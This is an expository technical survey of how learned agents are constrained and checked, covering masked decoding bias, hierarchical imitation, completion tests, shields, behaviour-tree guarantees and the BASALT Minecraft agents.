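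Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, measure the change at a single step as log(1/α), where α is the probability the model originally gave to the allowed options. This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It is 0.22 for α = 0.8 and 3.9 for α = 0.02. They studied language models that had to answer questions in a fixed data format. A model that would naturally start with a sentence has to start with a curly bracket instead, and then continue from an opening it would almost never have written. When asked to solve 3(2*x* − 1) = 81, one model under this constraint gave a perfectly formatted answer of 27, which is 81 divided by 3, instead of the correct answer, 14.

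Their remedy is to let the model write a draft without the mask, then apply the mask while it copies the answer into the required format. With the draft in its context, the model is already likely to produce that format, so α is much higher. On a set of school mathematics problems, this raised the share of correct and properly formatted answers from 15.2% to 39.0% for a model with a billion parameters. The average over six models and four sets of problems rose from 32.9% to 43.5%.

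Masking also distorts choices over several steps, even when no single step looks extreme. *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (2026) gives an example in which a model writes three digits, each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the rule requires exactly one 1. The permitted results are 001, 010 and 100, and each should have probability 1/3. Under step-by-step masking, the first digit is still 0 or 1 with equal probability, because either can lead to a permitted result. A first digit of 1 leaves only 100, so 100 gets probability 1/2, while 001 and 010 get 1/4 each.

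Reddy and colleagues show that masking divides the original probability of a permitted run by the product of α over all its steps, where α is the share of the policy's probability that the rules permit at a step. Each of the three results started at 1/8. The mask removed half of the probability twice on the way to 100, which raised it to 1/2, and once on the way to each of the others, which raised them to 1/4. Masking thus favours runs that pass through places where the rules forbid most of what the policy was likely to do. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) attributes the problem to the fact that a masked model keeps each beginning even if the most probable ways to continue from it are errors. The same problem arises for an agent that is allowed to throw away its last food but not to start luring without any.

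The case against masks is weaker than these examples suggest. *Constrained Decoding* (2026) argues that masking the final answer generally improves it, because masking moves probability from invalid answers to valid ones. The argument compares answers that follow the same reasoning, and assumes that at least one permitted token always has some probability. Masking the reasoning helps only under further conditions. Like the success of drafting first, this argument favours letting an agent built on a language model reason freely and masking only the action it then takes.

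A very low α can also indicate a problem. If the policy assigns 98% probability to ending the episode while the machine has the gate recorded as open, either the policy is in an unfamiliar situation or the record is wrong. An engineer can have the program rerun the completion test or switch to a recovery script whenever α falls below a threshold.

### Training for sub-tasks

Someone has to divide the demonstrations by sub-task to train a policy for each one. In the hierarchical behaviour cloning of Le and colleagues, the expert supplies recordings with the sub-tasks marked. A program cuts each recording at the marks, adds each piece to the training set for its sub-task, and trains one policy on each set. If the completion tests are also learned, the expert labels whether the sub-task is finished at each moment.

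Marking recordings by hand is slow, so engineers look for events that can mark them automatically. Zhu and colleagues split their recordings wherever the robot's gripper opens or closes. That works for picking things up and putting them down, but a player building a pen produces no comparable signal.

It also matters where one sub-task ends and the next begins. In *FurnitureVLA*, Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a policy for two robot arms that assemble full-size IKEA furniture. They ended each sub-task after the arms had withdrawn, rather than when the parts joined. While the arms are still touching the furniture, small errors produce large differences in position, which would carry over into the next sub-task, but runs look much more alike once the arms are clear.

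Sharma and colleagues' method needs no marking. It learns to assign a code to each moment of an uncut recording, along with a policy for each code and a rule for switching between codes. The rule can use only what has happened so far, because the future is unknown when the agent runs. On four simulated control tasks, the method scored about as well as a similar one without sub-tasks. But the codes need not correspond to the sub-tasks an expert would name, so someone would have to match the two before an expert-written machine could use the codes.

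When the expert also corrects the learner's own runs, as in DAgger, knowing the sub-tasks can save the expert much work. In the version by Le and colleagues, the expert first checks whether the whole run succeeded and does nothing more if it did. If the run failed, the expert marks the right sub-task at each point where the learner chose one. Up to the learner's first wrong choice, the expert also checks whether each sub-task succeeded, and gives step-by-step corrections only for those that failed.

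They prove a bound on the expert's effort relative to ordinary DAgger, leaving aside the check of whole runs that both need. Let *H* be the number of sub-tasks in a run and *L* the maximum number of steps in each, and suppose every mark, check or correction takes one unit of effort. The ratio is then at most

(*H* + *H* + *L*) / (*H* × *L*)

This ratio is 1,012 / 6,000, or 17%, for six sub-tasks of 1,000 steps each, and about 4% for 77 sub-tasks of 78 steps each. The proof assumes that the learner can represent the expert's own policies, which the earlier discussion of cloning gave reason to doubt. In the paper's experiment, an agent had to cross mazes of 16 rooms without stepping into lava. The method approached 100% success in fewer than 1,000 practice mazes, and after early training its queries were mostly about sub-tasks rather than single steps.

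An expert-written machine reduces even this effort, because it supplies the right sub-task at each point. Le and colleagues came close to this with the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the agent must fetch a key and open a door. The expert lists four sub-tasks once, with a simple detector for each. The program can then do the higher-level marking, and the expert does not need to be able to play the game.

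Applying the constraint only when the agent runs creates a mismatch with its training. Suppose most of the recorded players looked for cows before they built anything, but the machine requires building first. The agent will then often face situations it rarely saw in training, such as standing beside a finished pen before it has found any animals. Its policy may also keep proposing actions the machine forbids. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) cites earlier studies in which policies with no information about a filter did this repeatedly. With a mask, the agent still takes a permitted action, whereas a program that only refuses the forbidden action may leave it standing still.

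The obvious fix is to apply the constraint during training too. Most of the evidence on this comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from rewards. Huang and Ontañón trained agents to harvest resources in a simple strategy game of up to 200 steps. On the largest map, an agent that picks a square at random has only a 2 in 576 chance of finding a unit it can command. Agents trained with a mask that blocked invalid choices reached a score of 40 on all four map sizes. Agents penalized for invalid choices instead could reach 40 on the smallest map, but averaged no more than 1 on the others.

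However, the masked agents depended on the mask. When Huang and Ontañón removed it after training, the average score fell to 33.5 on the smallest map and 17.4 on the largest, where the agents selected an invalid square about 150 times per game. Masking sets the training signal for a forbidden action to zero, so an agent never learns that the action is bad.

According to *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024), this dependence is not a problem as long as the filter stays in use. *Turning Safety into Competence* keeps the same filter in training and in use so that the policy learns to do the task in ways that rarely need correction. The filter need not permanently reduce performance either, since *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* proves that a learner that does not account for the filter can eventually perform as well as one trained with the safety constraints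 in mind.

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that when a filter replaces an action during training, the program must credit the outcome to the replacement action. Otherwise the agent learns false effects for actions it never took. The book also suggests penalising the policy for the size of each correction, so that it learns to propose safe actions and relies less on the filter. For a cloned policy, the simplest equivalent is to have the demonstrators follow the machine's order when they record.

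### Abstract machines and the best permitted policy

*Reinforcement Learning with Hierarchies of Machines* (Parr and Russell, 1997) introduced hierarchical abstract machines, which let learning fill the gaps in a hand-written program. Each machine has four kinds of state: an action state performs an action in the world, a call state runs another machine, a stop state returns to the caller, and a choice state leaves open what happens next. The expert can write anything from a nearly empty machine to a complete solution, and the agent learns only what to do at the choice states.

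The test problem was a grid of corridors with about 3,600 positions, in which each move had a 20% chance of going astray. At the top level, the machine chose one of four directions at each junction. Below that, it chose whether to deal with an obstacle by backing away and trying again or by following the wall. Following the wall failed at obstacles that curved inwards, while backing away always worked but could waste time. The designers did not have to pick one method, because the agent learned where to use each.

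The mathematics combines the world and the machine into one problem, whose states are pairs of a world state *s* and a machine state *m*. Outside choice states only one thing can happen, so learning can skip straight from one choice to the next. After each stretch, the agent updates its estimate *Q* of how good the last choice *a* was:

*Q*([*s*, *m*], *a*) ← *Q*([*s*, *m*], *a*) + η (*r* + β*V* − *Q*([*s*, *m*], *a*))

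Here *r* is the reward collected since that choice, *V* is the estimated value of the best option at the new choice point, β discounts later rewards according to the time elapsed, and η sets the size of the update. Parr and Russell prove that, for problems with finitely many states and under standard conditions on exploration and step size, this update converges to the best policy the machine permits.

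The best policy a machine permits can still be a bad one. For example, one very simple machine has only the rule "repeatedly choose right or down". If the only route to the goal includes a step up, every permitted policy fails, and more training will not help. Similarly, an agent bound to the fixed pen order can learn the quickest way to build and then search, but it can never discover that collecting a cow on the way to the building site would save time.

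In exchange, the constrained agent learns much faster. It reached a given level of performance after 270,000 learning steps, while an ordinary agent needed 9,000,000. Even after 20,000,000 steps the ordinary agent had not caught up, although the best unconstrained policy must be at least as good as the best constrained one. An expert's restriction can therefore help even when it rules out the ideal solution, if training would not have found that solution anyway. Parr and Russell point out that the speed-up reflects the knowledge built into the machine. Their theory also assumes that the agent can observe the complete state of the world, which few robots can.

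Later researchers tried to reduce how much the expert has to write by hand. *Automatic formation of the structure of abstract machines in hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2018) generates candidate machines for each group of similar situations and discards the poor ones. *Hierarchies of Reward Machines* (2022) learns machines that call one another, and rejects any candidate in which two exits from a state could be open at once. Le and colleagues kept the human expert but asked for demonstrations and corrections instead of a program. When they combined expert-chosen sub-tasks with skills learned by trial and error, they still needed a hand-written test to detect when each sub-task had ended, and they left learning that test as an open question.

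### How the program knows that a sub-task is finished

Everything in the cycle depends on the completion test, since the machine state changes only when it returns true or time runs out. There are four common kinds:

| Kind of test | Example for the pen | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Written rule | The agent has placed twelve fences and a gate | Returns true even if the fence has a gap |
| Learned classifier | A network recognises a closed pen in the frame | Unreliable in villages unlike its training images |
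| External receipt | The game reports two cows inside the fence | Often unavailable |
| Timeout | The agent has been building for a minute | Shows only that time has passed |

A receipt, such as a booking confirmation, comes from a system other than the agent. It is usually the most reliable test, and software agents can often get one. Robots and game-playing agents mostly have to judge from camera images, as Goecks and colleagues' agent did with its learned classifier.

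A timeout is a useful backstop, but the program should not record a timed-out sub-task as completed. Le and colleagues use one test for whether a sub-task has ended and another for whether it has succeeded. The agent receives a reward of 1 for success, −1 for ending without success, and a small penalty for every other step.

Zhu and colleagues combine two kinds of test, advancing to the next step only when a learned classifier and a written rule agree, and only after a minimum time in the current step. For picking something up, the rule requires that the gripper has been told to close and that its fingers are still some distance apart, which means there is something between them. Putting an object down counts only after a grasp and a release. Steps such as pushing have no such sign from the gripper, so the classifier decides alone. In tests, the simulator confirmed 68.2% of the advances within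 the next three batches of actions, compared with 23.2% without the rule.

Marking a sub-task as finished too early is usually more harmful than failing to notice that it is finished. If the test for building returns true while the fence still has a gap, the machine starts the search for animals. The masks and scripts that keep a correct run in order now serve the new sub-task, so they may prevent the agent from repairing the fence, and the cows will later walk out through the gap.

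If the test fails to detect that a pen is finished, the agent keeps building. Often this only wastes time, and a timeout limits how much. But it can do harm if further work undoes the result, as when the next click reopens the gate, or if the episode has a short deadline. The expert should therefore set the test for each sub-task according to which error would do more harm. The pen suits a strict test, while a search for animals can end on weaker evidence if the agent can easily search again.

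The test runs repeatedly, so even a small error rate adds up. Suppose a test wrongly returns true in 1% of checks, and errors are independent. Over 100 checks of an unfinished sub-task, the probability of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Requiring two positive results in a row would reduce this to about 1%. In practice, successive camera frames are nearly identical, so errors tend to come in runs and the benefit is smaller.

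### Learned progress trackers

Many recent robot systems predict progress through a sub-task as a number from 0 to 1 and start the next one when the number passes a threshold. Ma and colleagues train one network to output this number along with the arm movements. They divide each sub-task into *N* simple movements, such as picking up, placing and withdrawing, which count equally toward progress. Halfway through the second of four movements, for example, the correct value is 1/4 + 1/8 = 0.375.

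While the robot runs, the program changes sub-task only after two progress predictions reach the 0.95 threshold, either consecutively or at least three predictions apart. Average success over three pieces of furniture was 80%, compared with 48% for the same network trained on whole assemblies with one general instruction. The two systems differ in both the division into sub-tasks and the progress signal, so the comparison cannot show how much the tracker contributed.

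Luo and Wang isolated the effect of the learned progress tracker by comparing it with the simulator's own signal that a sub-task was finished. Their robot had to complete three sub-tasks in a row that it had only practised separately. It moved to the next sub-task either when the tracker's predicted progress exceeded 0.9 twice in succession or when the simulator signalled completion. The robot completed all three sub-tasks in 50.8% of runs with the simulator's signal and 38.3% with the tracker. The tracker did slightly better over the first two sub-tasks (86.7% against 82.5%), so it fell behind on the third. Even with perfect knowledge of completion, the robot failed to finish almost half of the runs, which means that weak skills caused more failures than bad timing did.

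For agents based on language models, the simplest tracker is the model's own judgment of whether a sub-task is finished. *ProLoop* (Zou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 134 household tasks in a text-based simulation, where a language model also chose the sub-tasks. Judging from its record of the run, the model moved on at the right moment in 68.7% of cases, too early in 16.1% and too late in 11.9%. In the other 3.3%, it never detected that the sub-task was finished.

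An alternative method writes out the conditions that a finished sub-task should satisfy, such as "the mug is hot". After every action, a small trained network compares each condition with the known facts and classes it as supported, unresolved or contradicted. The agent moves on to the next sub-task only if all conditions are supported, and a contradiction prompts it to correct itself. With this method, the agent made 98.7% of its changes between sub-tasks on time and none too early.

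This system raised overall success from 85.1% to 96.5%, with no difference on the easier tasks. When Zou and colleagues kept the written conditions but let the language model judge them, success was 86.6%, so writing the conditions down was not enough by itself. Extracting the facts is easier in a text simulator than elsewhere, because a simple program can get them from the simulator's messages. On a real robot, where another model had to extract them from camera images, the system succeeded in 18 of 20 trials.

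Carefully checking whether a sub-task is complete takes time, and most moments are far from the end of one. *Reasoning on Call* (2026) therefore uses a fast predictor that can only request a change of sub-task. When it does, a slower reasoning model is called to confirm that the current sub-task is complete. Changes are rare in the recordings, so training samples the moments around them twice as densely.

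Trackers also differ in whether they can go backwards. In the system of Zhu and colleagues, the current step only moves forward, so if the robot drops a bowl after the step has changed, the machine cannot return to the step of picking it up. *Grana* (2026), which scores robot runs for use in training, handles slips within a sub-task. If a screw slips during the seventh of nine sub-tasks, progress on that sub-task returns to zero, but the six finished ones still count.

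The policy in *KeyMemVLA* (2026) goes further and re-estimates the current sub-task in every cycle, so it can return to earlier work. The paper distinguishes estimating which stage the robot is in from verifying that an operation is finished and can be recorded. A state machine that enforces an order needs this verification. The current frame may be enough to show that the agent is standing by a pen, but before the machine permits luring, it must verify that the fence is closed on the side the agent cannot see.

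## What can be guaranteed when some parts are learned

Some statements about a constrained agent hold on every run, while others hold only usually. The hand-written state machine is finite, so a program can check all of it before the agent starts. Nobody can check a neural network's behaviour in every possible situation this way. Anything that depends on the network must therefore be measured, or the system must be designed to give the same result whatever the network does.

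### Checking the machine by itself

The pen graph has six sub-tasks, so its completion vector has 2⁶ = 64 possible values. An agent that starts from all zeros and finishes one eligible sub-task at a time can reach only nine of them. A program can list these nine and confirm that none has the animals lured in while the pen is unfinished. It can also confirm that every one except the last leaves some sub-task eligible, and that the job can be completed from each.

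Larger machines need a search that works backwards. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) describes one that starts with the set of bad states. It repeatedly adds every state where, for any action the agent takes, the environment has some response that leads into the set, and it stops when there are no more states to add. This takes time proportional to the size of the graph. To look for dead ends, the expert can count any unfinished state with no permitted move as bad.

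The result depends on which environment behaviors the model includes. The pen task had a dead end when finishing one search for animals made the other impossible, but the backward search detects this dead end only if the model includes the possibility that the cows wander off.

Such checks show that a route to the end exists, but the agent may never complete it. *Progress Constraints for Reinforcement Learning in Behavior Trees* (Rietz, Kartašev and colleagues, 2026) uses a theorem that gives conditions under which it will. The theorem applies to controllers, meaning the policies or scripts for the sub-tasks, numbered in their intended order. If each controller gives up control within *h* steps and never returns the world to a situation that belongs to an earlier controller, control can only move forward, so *J* controllers finish the job within *J* × *h* steps. A luring policy would violate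 the time condition by standing still, or the progress condition by breaking the fence on its way in.

### A proven controller behind the learned one

One way to meet both conditions is to keep an older, proven controller in reserve. Sprague and Ögren (2018), in *Adding Neural Network Controllers to Behavior Trees without Destroying Performance Guarantees*, start from a behaviour tree that contains a model-based controller, which engineers have derived from the equations of motion and proved to reach its goal. A neural network might do the same job faster, but simply swapping it in would lose the proof. They keep both, add an emergency controller, and choose among the three at every tick:

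```
if the state is not safe:     run the emergency controller
else if the time is used up:  run the model-based controller
else:                         run the neural network
```

This arrangement is safe and reaches the goal in finite time under four conditions:

- From a buffer zone around the danger, the emergency controller always avoids the danger and returns the system to the safe area in finite time. The buffer is wider than the largest step that the other controllers can take.
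- The model-based controller reaches the goal within a fixed time from any state in a known region.
- The emergency controller stays inactive throughout that region and active outside it.
- The network's time runs out after a fixed period, and its goal is the same as the model-based controller's.

The safety proof relies on the buffer being wide enough that the network cannot carry the system across it in one step, however badly it acts, so the emergency controller can always act in time. The convergence proof relies on the network's time limit. Once that time is used up, the network never acts again and the other two controllers reach the goal as they would have without it, so the network can delay success by at most that limit.

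Neither argument depends on what the network has learned, so the guarantee would hold even if the network acted at random, as long as its steps stayed small enough. The guarantee comes entirely from the hand-made parts, and the network only improves efficiency.

The third condition prevents a deadlock in which the emergency controller pushes the system away from danger, the model-based controller brings it back, and the two alternate forever. The two regions are hard to match exactly, so Sprague and Ögren also prove a version with two thresholds. The emergency controller takes over when the system leaves a large region, and keeps control until the system is well inside a smaller one, from which the model-based controller is sure to succeed. If the system is in the large region but outside the area where the model-based controller works, it must leave the large region in finite time so that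 the emergency controller can bring it back.

The example is a cart that must swing a hanging pole upright and balance it. The network learned by imitation from 354,918 pairs of a state and its optimal force. It was imprecise when the pole was close to upright, so the model-based controller always took over there.

| Controller | Time to finish (s) | Total impulse (N·s) |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 10.25 | 3.70 |
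| Neural network alone | 10.25 | 3.73 |
| Model-based alone | 20.16 | 8.40 |
| Combined tree | 14.79 | 4.48 |

In this example, the guarantee made the combined tree take 44% longer than the network alone, but the tree was still much faster than the proven controller.

The method requires an existing controller that is certain to do the job, and engineers usually turn to learning because they don't have one. In the pen task, a script could back up a learned policy for closing the gate, provided that the script also got the agent into position, but no one has a proven script for luring cows.

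*An Extended Convergence Result for Behaviour Tree Controllers* (Sprague and Ögren, 2023) extends the analysis to the rest of the tree. A physically safe learned controller may still undo a condition that another part of the tree depends on. The paper therefore replaces the safety check with a "Risk OK" condition and the emergency controller with one called "Reduce risk". Together these must prevent the network from causing any switch between parts of the tree that the old controller could not have caused. For a learned gate-closing policy, an unacceptable risk would include walking off with food in hand, because the animals would follow the agent out of the pen. The new theorem also covers trees that pass through the same controllers repeatedly, which earlier proofs had excluded, as long as the system eventually leaves each loop.

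### Learned choices inside a scripted fighter

A designer can also let the network make only those choices that cannot break the rules. Broll, Hausknecht and colleagues (2019) did this in *Customizing Scripted Bots* with a Minecraft character that fights waves of enemies in a closed arena. The original bot had hand-written code for finding paths, attacking and managing its inventory, and chose its next target from a fixed priority list. The researchers replaced the list with a network trained on 33 recordings of human players and kept the rest of the script.

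They then tested two rules that the script had always followed: the bot should not die with unused healing items, and it should throw away useless items within a minute. Human players broke the first rule in 5 of the 33 recordings and the second in 23. A policy that accurately imitated all of the players' behaviour would have learned to break them too. The hybrid bot broke neither rule in any recorded run, because the network could only choose a target, and the inventory code ran regardless of which target it chose.

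A purely cloned agent also broke no rules, but only because it died before it could pick anything up. In 92% of its runs it never attacked. Compliance figures mean little for an agent that never reaches situations where the rules apply.

The hybrid preserved the script's rules better than its fighting ability. The scripted bot reached the seventh and last level in 12% of runs, while the hybrid seldom reached the fourth. The network chose targets as people do, but people dodge and sidestep when they go after archers, and the script had no code for either. A change can therefore preserve a guarantee about one part of a script while making the whole agent perform worse.

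### Temporal logic imitation

Broll and colleagues kept the skills scripted. Wang, Figueroa and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal Logic Imitation*, sought guarantees for skills that a robot arm learns from demonstrations. In their main example, the arm scoops soup and carries it to a target while people push the arm.

The expert supplies three yes-or-no sensors and a formula in linear temporal logic. The sensors report whether the spoon is touching the soup, whether it holds soup, and whether it has reached the target. Each combination of readings that occurs defines one of four modes: reaching, scooping, transporting and done. The formula specifies which changes of mode are allowed and requires that the task eventually be finished. A program converts the formula into an automaton, a state machine that picks the next mode from the current readings. The demonstrations show only the four modes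 in order, but the formula also allows steps back, so if someone knocks the soup off the spoon, the automaton sends the robot to scoop again.

Each mode has its own learned policy, which must eventually move the arm to the next mode (reachability) and keep it in the current mode until then (invariance).

The form of the policy secures reachability. It gives the arm's velocity as

*ẋ* = sum over *k* of γₖ(*x*) *A*ₖ (*x* − *x*\*)

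Here *x* is the arm's position, *x*\* is a target point on the border with the next mode, and each matrix *A*ₖ describes a simple motion. The positive weights γₖ blend these motions. Training fits the motions to the demonstrations but allows only matrices for which a measure of distance from *x*\* keeps shrinking. The arm therefore heads for *x*\* from any starting position, including positions no demonstrator visited.

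Invariance is harder because the robot is not given the borders of each mode and has to find them by making mistakes. When the sensors detect that the arm has left a mode wrongly, the program places a flat boundary, or cut, at the last good position, with the failure on one side and the target on the other. It then weakens any motion towards the cut as the arm gets closer, down to zero at the cut, and leaves motion along the cut unchanged, so the robot does not repeat that mistake. Without the cuts, the automaton can loop forever. For example, the spoon leaves the soup too early, the automaton sends it back, and the same policy takes it out along the same path.

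Wang and colleagues prove that the resulting motion satisfies the formula if three assumptions hold. Every mode must be convex, meaning that the straight line between any two points in it stays inside it. People may disturb the robot only finitely many times, and no disturbance may put it in a mode absent from the demonstrations.

Their simulated tests show why the form of the policy matters. They moved the starting positions away from the demonstrations by random amounts and measured success at reaching the target within a single mode:

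| Policy | No displacement | Small | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloned neural network | 88.9% | 72.4% | 58.6% |
| Cloned network with cuts | 91.9% | 83.6% | 76.0% |
| Stable policy | 100% | 97.0% | 86.9% |
| Stable policy with cuts | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Cuts kept the cloned network inside the mode, but it could then get stuck at a point other than the target. Six people disturbed the scooping in 30 trials on a real arm, and the robot eventually succeeded in all 30.

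Because the guarantee holds only eventually, the robot may spill soup before it learns where the border is. This is acceptable only if someone can refill the pot. The same method would be useless for learning when not to press Escape, since the first mistake ends the episode.

### Shielding

Shielding also prevents the first mistake. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* proposed building a monitor, called a shield, from a temporal logic formula. The shield corrects the learner's action only when that action would violate the formula. According to Könighofer and colleagues, a shield can either replace a bad action after the agent chooses it or give the agent a list of safe actions beforehand, which amounts to masking.

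A shield accounts for dangers further ahead than a list of forbidden actions does. In one example, a drone flies through a grid of buildings in a wind that may push it sideways. From some collision-free cells, the wind could carry the drone into a wall whichever way it moves. The backward search marks these cells as dangerous, and the shield prevents the drone from entering them.

A shield requires a model of how the world responds to actions, but it works with any policy from the first step of training. Wang and colleagues' temporal logic imitation needs no such model, but it works only with a stable type of policy and learns from its failures. It also comes with a proof that the task will be completed, whereas a shield, like any monitor that only refuses actions, can at most keep completion possible.

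If some risk is unavoidable, the shield can permit any action that keeps the chance of disaster within a set limit, assuming the agent acts as safely as possible afterwards. This does not limit the risk of a whole run. Könighofer and colleagues describe a four-step task with a risk limit of 10%, where a risky action fails 10% of the time and a safe one never does. The shield permits the risky action at every step, because the agent could take only safe actions afterwards. An agent that chooses the risky action all four times fails with probability 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%.

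When no model is available, a program can learn an approximation of the backward search from experience. Rietz and colleagues do this to stop the controllers in a behaviour tree from undoing each other's work. Let *l*(*x*) be positive in any situation *x* where earlier progress is intact. The value of *x* is then

*V*(*x*) = min[ *l*(*x*), max over actions of *V*(next situation) ]

The value of a situation equals the value of the worst moment on the best path from it. The program masks actions that lead to situations with low values.

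The method was tested on a simulated warehouse robot that fetched and delivered items while avoiding a forklift, with 1,000 runs for each version. The robot succeeded in 78% of runs when it learned its skills without the constraints, and in 93% when it trained under them. Adding the constraints only after training reduced success to 44%. Some policies had learned to place an item by dropping it from a height, and they ran out of time once the constraints blocked this. Even the best version came too close to the forklift in 19% of runs, so an estimated backward search does not give the certainty of an exact one.

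### How success rates combine

Most learned sub-tasks have a measured success rate instead of a proof. If each of six sub-tasks succeeds 95% of the time and failures are independent, the whole job succeeds with probability 0.95⁶, or 74%. If each sub-task can be retried once, it fails only when both attempts fail, so its success rate rises to 1 − 0.05² = 99.75%. The job then succeeds with probability 0.9975⁶, about 98.5%.

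The 74% does not depend heavily on sub-tasks failing independently. If each sub-task fails in 5% of runs, the job succeeds in between 70% of runs (if no two sub-tasks fail in the same run) and 95% (if they all fail in the same runs).

The 98.5% is much more fragile. The program has to detect the failure, the situation has to be reversible, and the second attempt has to be as likely to succeed as the first. Let *p* be the success rate of a first attempt, *d* the share of failures that the program detects, *r* the share of those that the agent can reverse, and *p*₂ the success rate of a second attempt. A sub-task with one retry then succeeds with probability

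*p* + (1 − *p*) × *d* × *r* × *p*₂

This gives the 99.75% above when *p* and *p*₂ are 95% and detection and reversal are perfect. Suppose instead the program detects 80% of failures, the agent can reverse 80% of those, and second attempts work 70% of the time because whatever caused the failure is often still there. Each sub-task then succeeds 97.2% of the time, and the whole job succeeds about 85% of the time.

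One sub-task can also cause another to fail. Rietz and colleagues' unconstrained robot dropped its item in 55% of runs, usually more than once, and each drop sent it back to grasping. It still succeeded in 78% of runs, so retries work well when the robot can pick the item up again, but the number of sub-tasks no longer determined the number of attempts. Retries also take time, and if six sub-tasks of 1,000 steps each fill the pen task's 6,000 steps, the agent cannot repeat any of them.

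### When the sensors are wrong

Every guarantee so far concerns the situation as the program represents it. Könighofer and colleagues note that a shield can prevent the agent from entering any state marked "collision", but cannot ensure that a vision system classifies an object correctly. Wang and colleagues say their method requires perfect sensors. The Minecraft fighter's rules were easier to enforce because they concerned its inventory, which the game records exactly.

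In the pen example, the state machine can guarantee that luring never starts until the completion test for building has returned true, but not that a pen exists. If the test wrongly returns true in 2% of runs, the agent may lure cows towards an unfinished pen in up to 2% of runs, however carefully someone has verified the machine. "Guaranteed behaviour" is therefore accurate for rules about the program's own records, but rules about the physical world are only as reliable as the sensors they depend on.

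One precaution is to permit an action only if it would be safe in every situation consistent with what the agent has observed. For the pen, the agent would have to check the unseen side of the fence before luring. Könighofer and colleagues report that such shields are feasible for some non-trivial problems, although computing them is much harder than when the agent can observe everything.

*To Do or Not to Do* (Ahmed, Akash and Begum, 2026) addresses perception directly for camera-based robots. It defines an "execution guarantee" for imitation policies, which holds in a region if the policy achieves its highest attainable success rate when started anywhere in that region. To find the region, a program generates the images the robot's camera would show from many positions near the demonstrations. It keeps the positions where the goal is visible and the image is similar to the training images,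 as measured by the policy's own vision network. While the robot runs, a recovery controller makes the smallest change to each command that will keep the arm inside the region.

In tests where a real arm sorted sweets, adding the recovery controller raised one policy's success rate from about 60% to 86%. When the researchers also pushed the arm off course and added unfamiliar objects, the same policy succeeded in 42% of runs without the controller and 84% with it. Under the formal version of the guarantee, a robot that stays in the region will reach its goal, but about one run in seven still failed even without these disturbances. The arm can have a familiar view of a sweet and still grip it badly, and the researchers acknowledge that their method does not model grasping. A job of six such sub-tasks, at 86% each and without retries, would succeed about 40% of the time.

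## Evidence from games: state machines against purely learned players

None of these guarantees covers an agent that has to build a pen in Minecraft from the screen image alone. Most of the evidence about such agents comes from the 2021 and 2022 competitions on BASALT (Benchmark for Agents that Solve Almost-Lifelike Tasks). BASALT has four Minecraft tasks: finding a cave, making a waterfall and photographing it, penning two animals, and building a house that suits its village. Each task is described in plain English and has no reward, so judges watched recordings of two agents at a time and decided which had done better. Goecks and colleagues won in 2021 as team KAIROS, with a separate state machine for each task.

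### The KAIROS agent

The organisers gave each team 40 to 80 human demonstrations per task, some unsuccessful, and allowed four days of computing for all four tasks together. Goecks and colleagues first tried to clone the whole behaviour, and also tried adversarial imitation, which trains a policy until a second network cannot tell its behaviour from a demonstrator's. Neither worked well with so little data and computing time, so they divided the job between two learned parts and three hand-made ones.

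The first learned part was an image classifier. People labelled 81,888 frames from the demonstrations, using 12 labels such as "open space", "has animals" and "inside cave", plus one for frames with nothing relevant. More than half of the labels were this last one, and only 0.8% were "animals inside pen", so training sampled the rarer labels more often. The classifier's input images were 64 × 64 pixels, so a distant cow covered only a few pixels.

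The second learned part was a cloned policy for walking around, trained separately for each task. *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (Shah, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reports that the team removed everything except movement from the recordings before training. The policy therefore never learned to place a block or end an episode.

The hand-made parts were the estimate of the agent's position, the scripts and the state machine. Whenever the classifier recognised something useful, the program marked it on a map at the estimated position. In each task, the cloned policy searched until the classifier detected the right kind of place, and scripts did most of the rest:

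| Task | Search ends at | Scripted steps |
|---|---|---|
| Cave | Inside of a cave | Throw a snowball, which ended the episode in 2021 |
| Waterfall | Mountain top | Stack blocks for height, pour the water, walk away, turn round, throw the snowball |
| Pen | Open ground | Build, return to known animals, lure them back, move away, turn round, throw the snowball |
| House | Open ground | Build, move away, turn round, throw the snowball |

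For the pen and the house, the building script replayed a human demonstrator's actions. Outside the pen task, the only real decision in the state machine was when to stop searching. Everything after that was a fixed sequence, so it is hard to separate the state machine from the scripts.

### What the judges preferred

Goecks and colleagues compared this hybrid agent with three other players. The engineered agent kept the classifier, the map, the scripts and the state machine, but wandered at random instead of using the cloned policy. The cloned agent learned everything from the demonstrations and had none of those four components. For the human player, they used a random selection of the competition's recordings.

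Seven people made 268 judgements. Each time, they watched two players attempt the same task and chose which did it best, which was fastest and which looked more human, or answered "none". TrueSkill, a system for ranking video game players, turned the choices into ratings. It estimates each player's skill as a mean with a standard deviation, which here was between about 1.2 and 2.5. The mean ratings for best performance were:

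| Task | Cloned | Engineered | Hybrid | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cave | 24.3 | 24.3 | 25.1 | 32.9 |
| Waterfall | 15.2 | 23.2 | 26.5 | 24.4 |
| Pen | 21.9 | 23.6 | 26.5 | 33.9 |
| House | 19.8 | 25.8 | 23.8 | 39.1 |
| All tasks | 20.3 | 24.2 | 25.5 | 32.6 |

At the default settings of the TrueSkill software, the overall ratings imply that the hybrid would do better than the cloned agent about 79% of the time and better than the engineered agent about 58% of the time. Its lead over the engineered agent is smaller than the standard deviation of either rating. There are also few judgements, with 268 spread over four tasks and six pairings of players, or about 11 for each pairing on each task.

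More than half of the hybrid's overall lead over cloning comes from the waterfall task. The hybrid even beat the human recordings on that task, but this is weaker evidence of its skill than it seems, because the people took longer to choose a spot and some were unable or unwilling to do the task as described.

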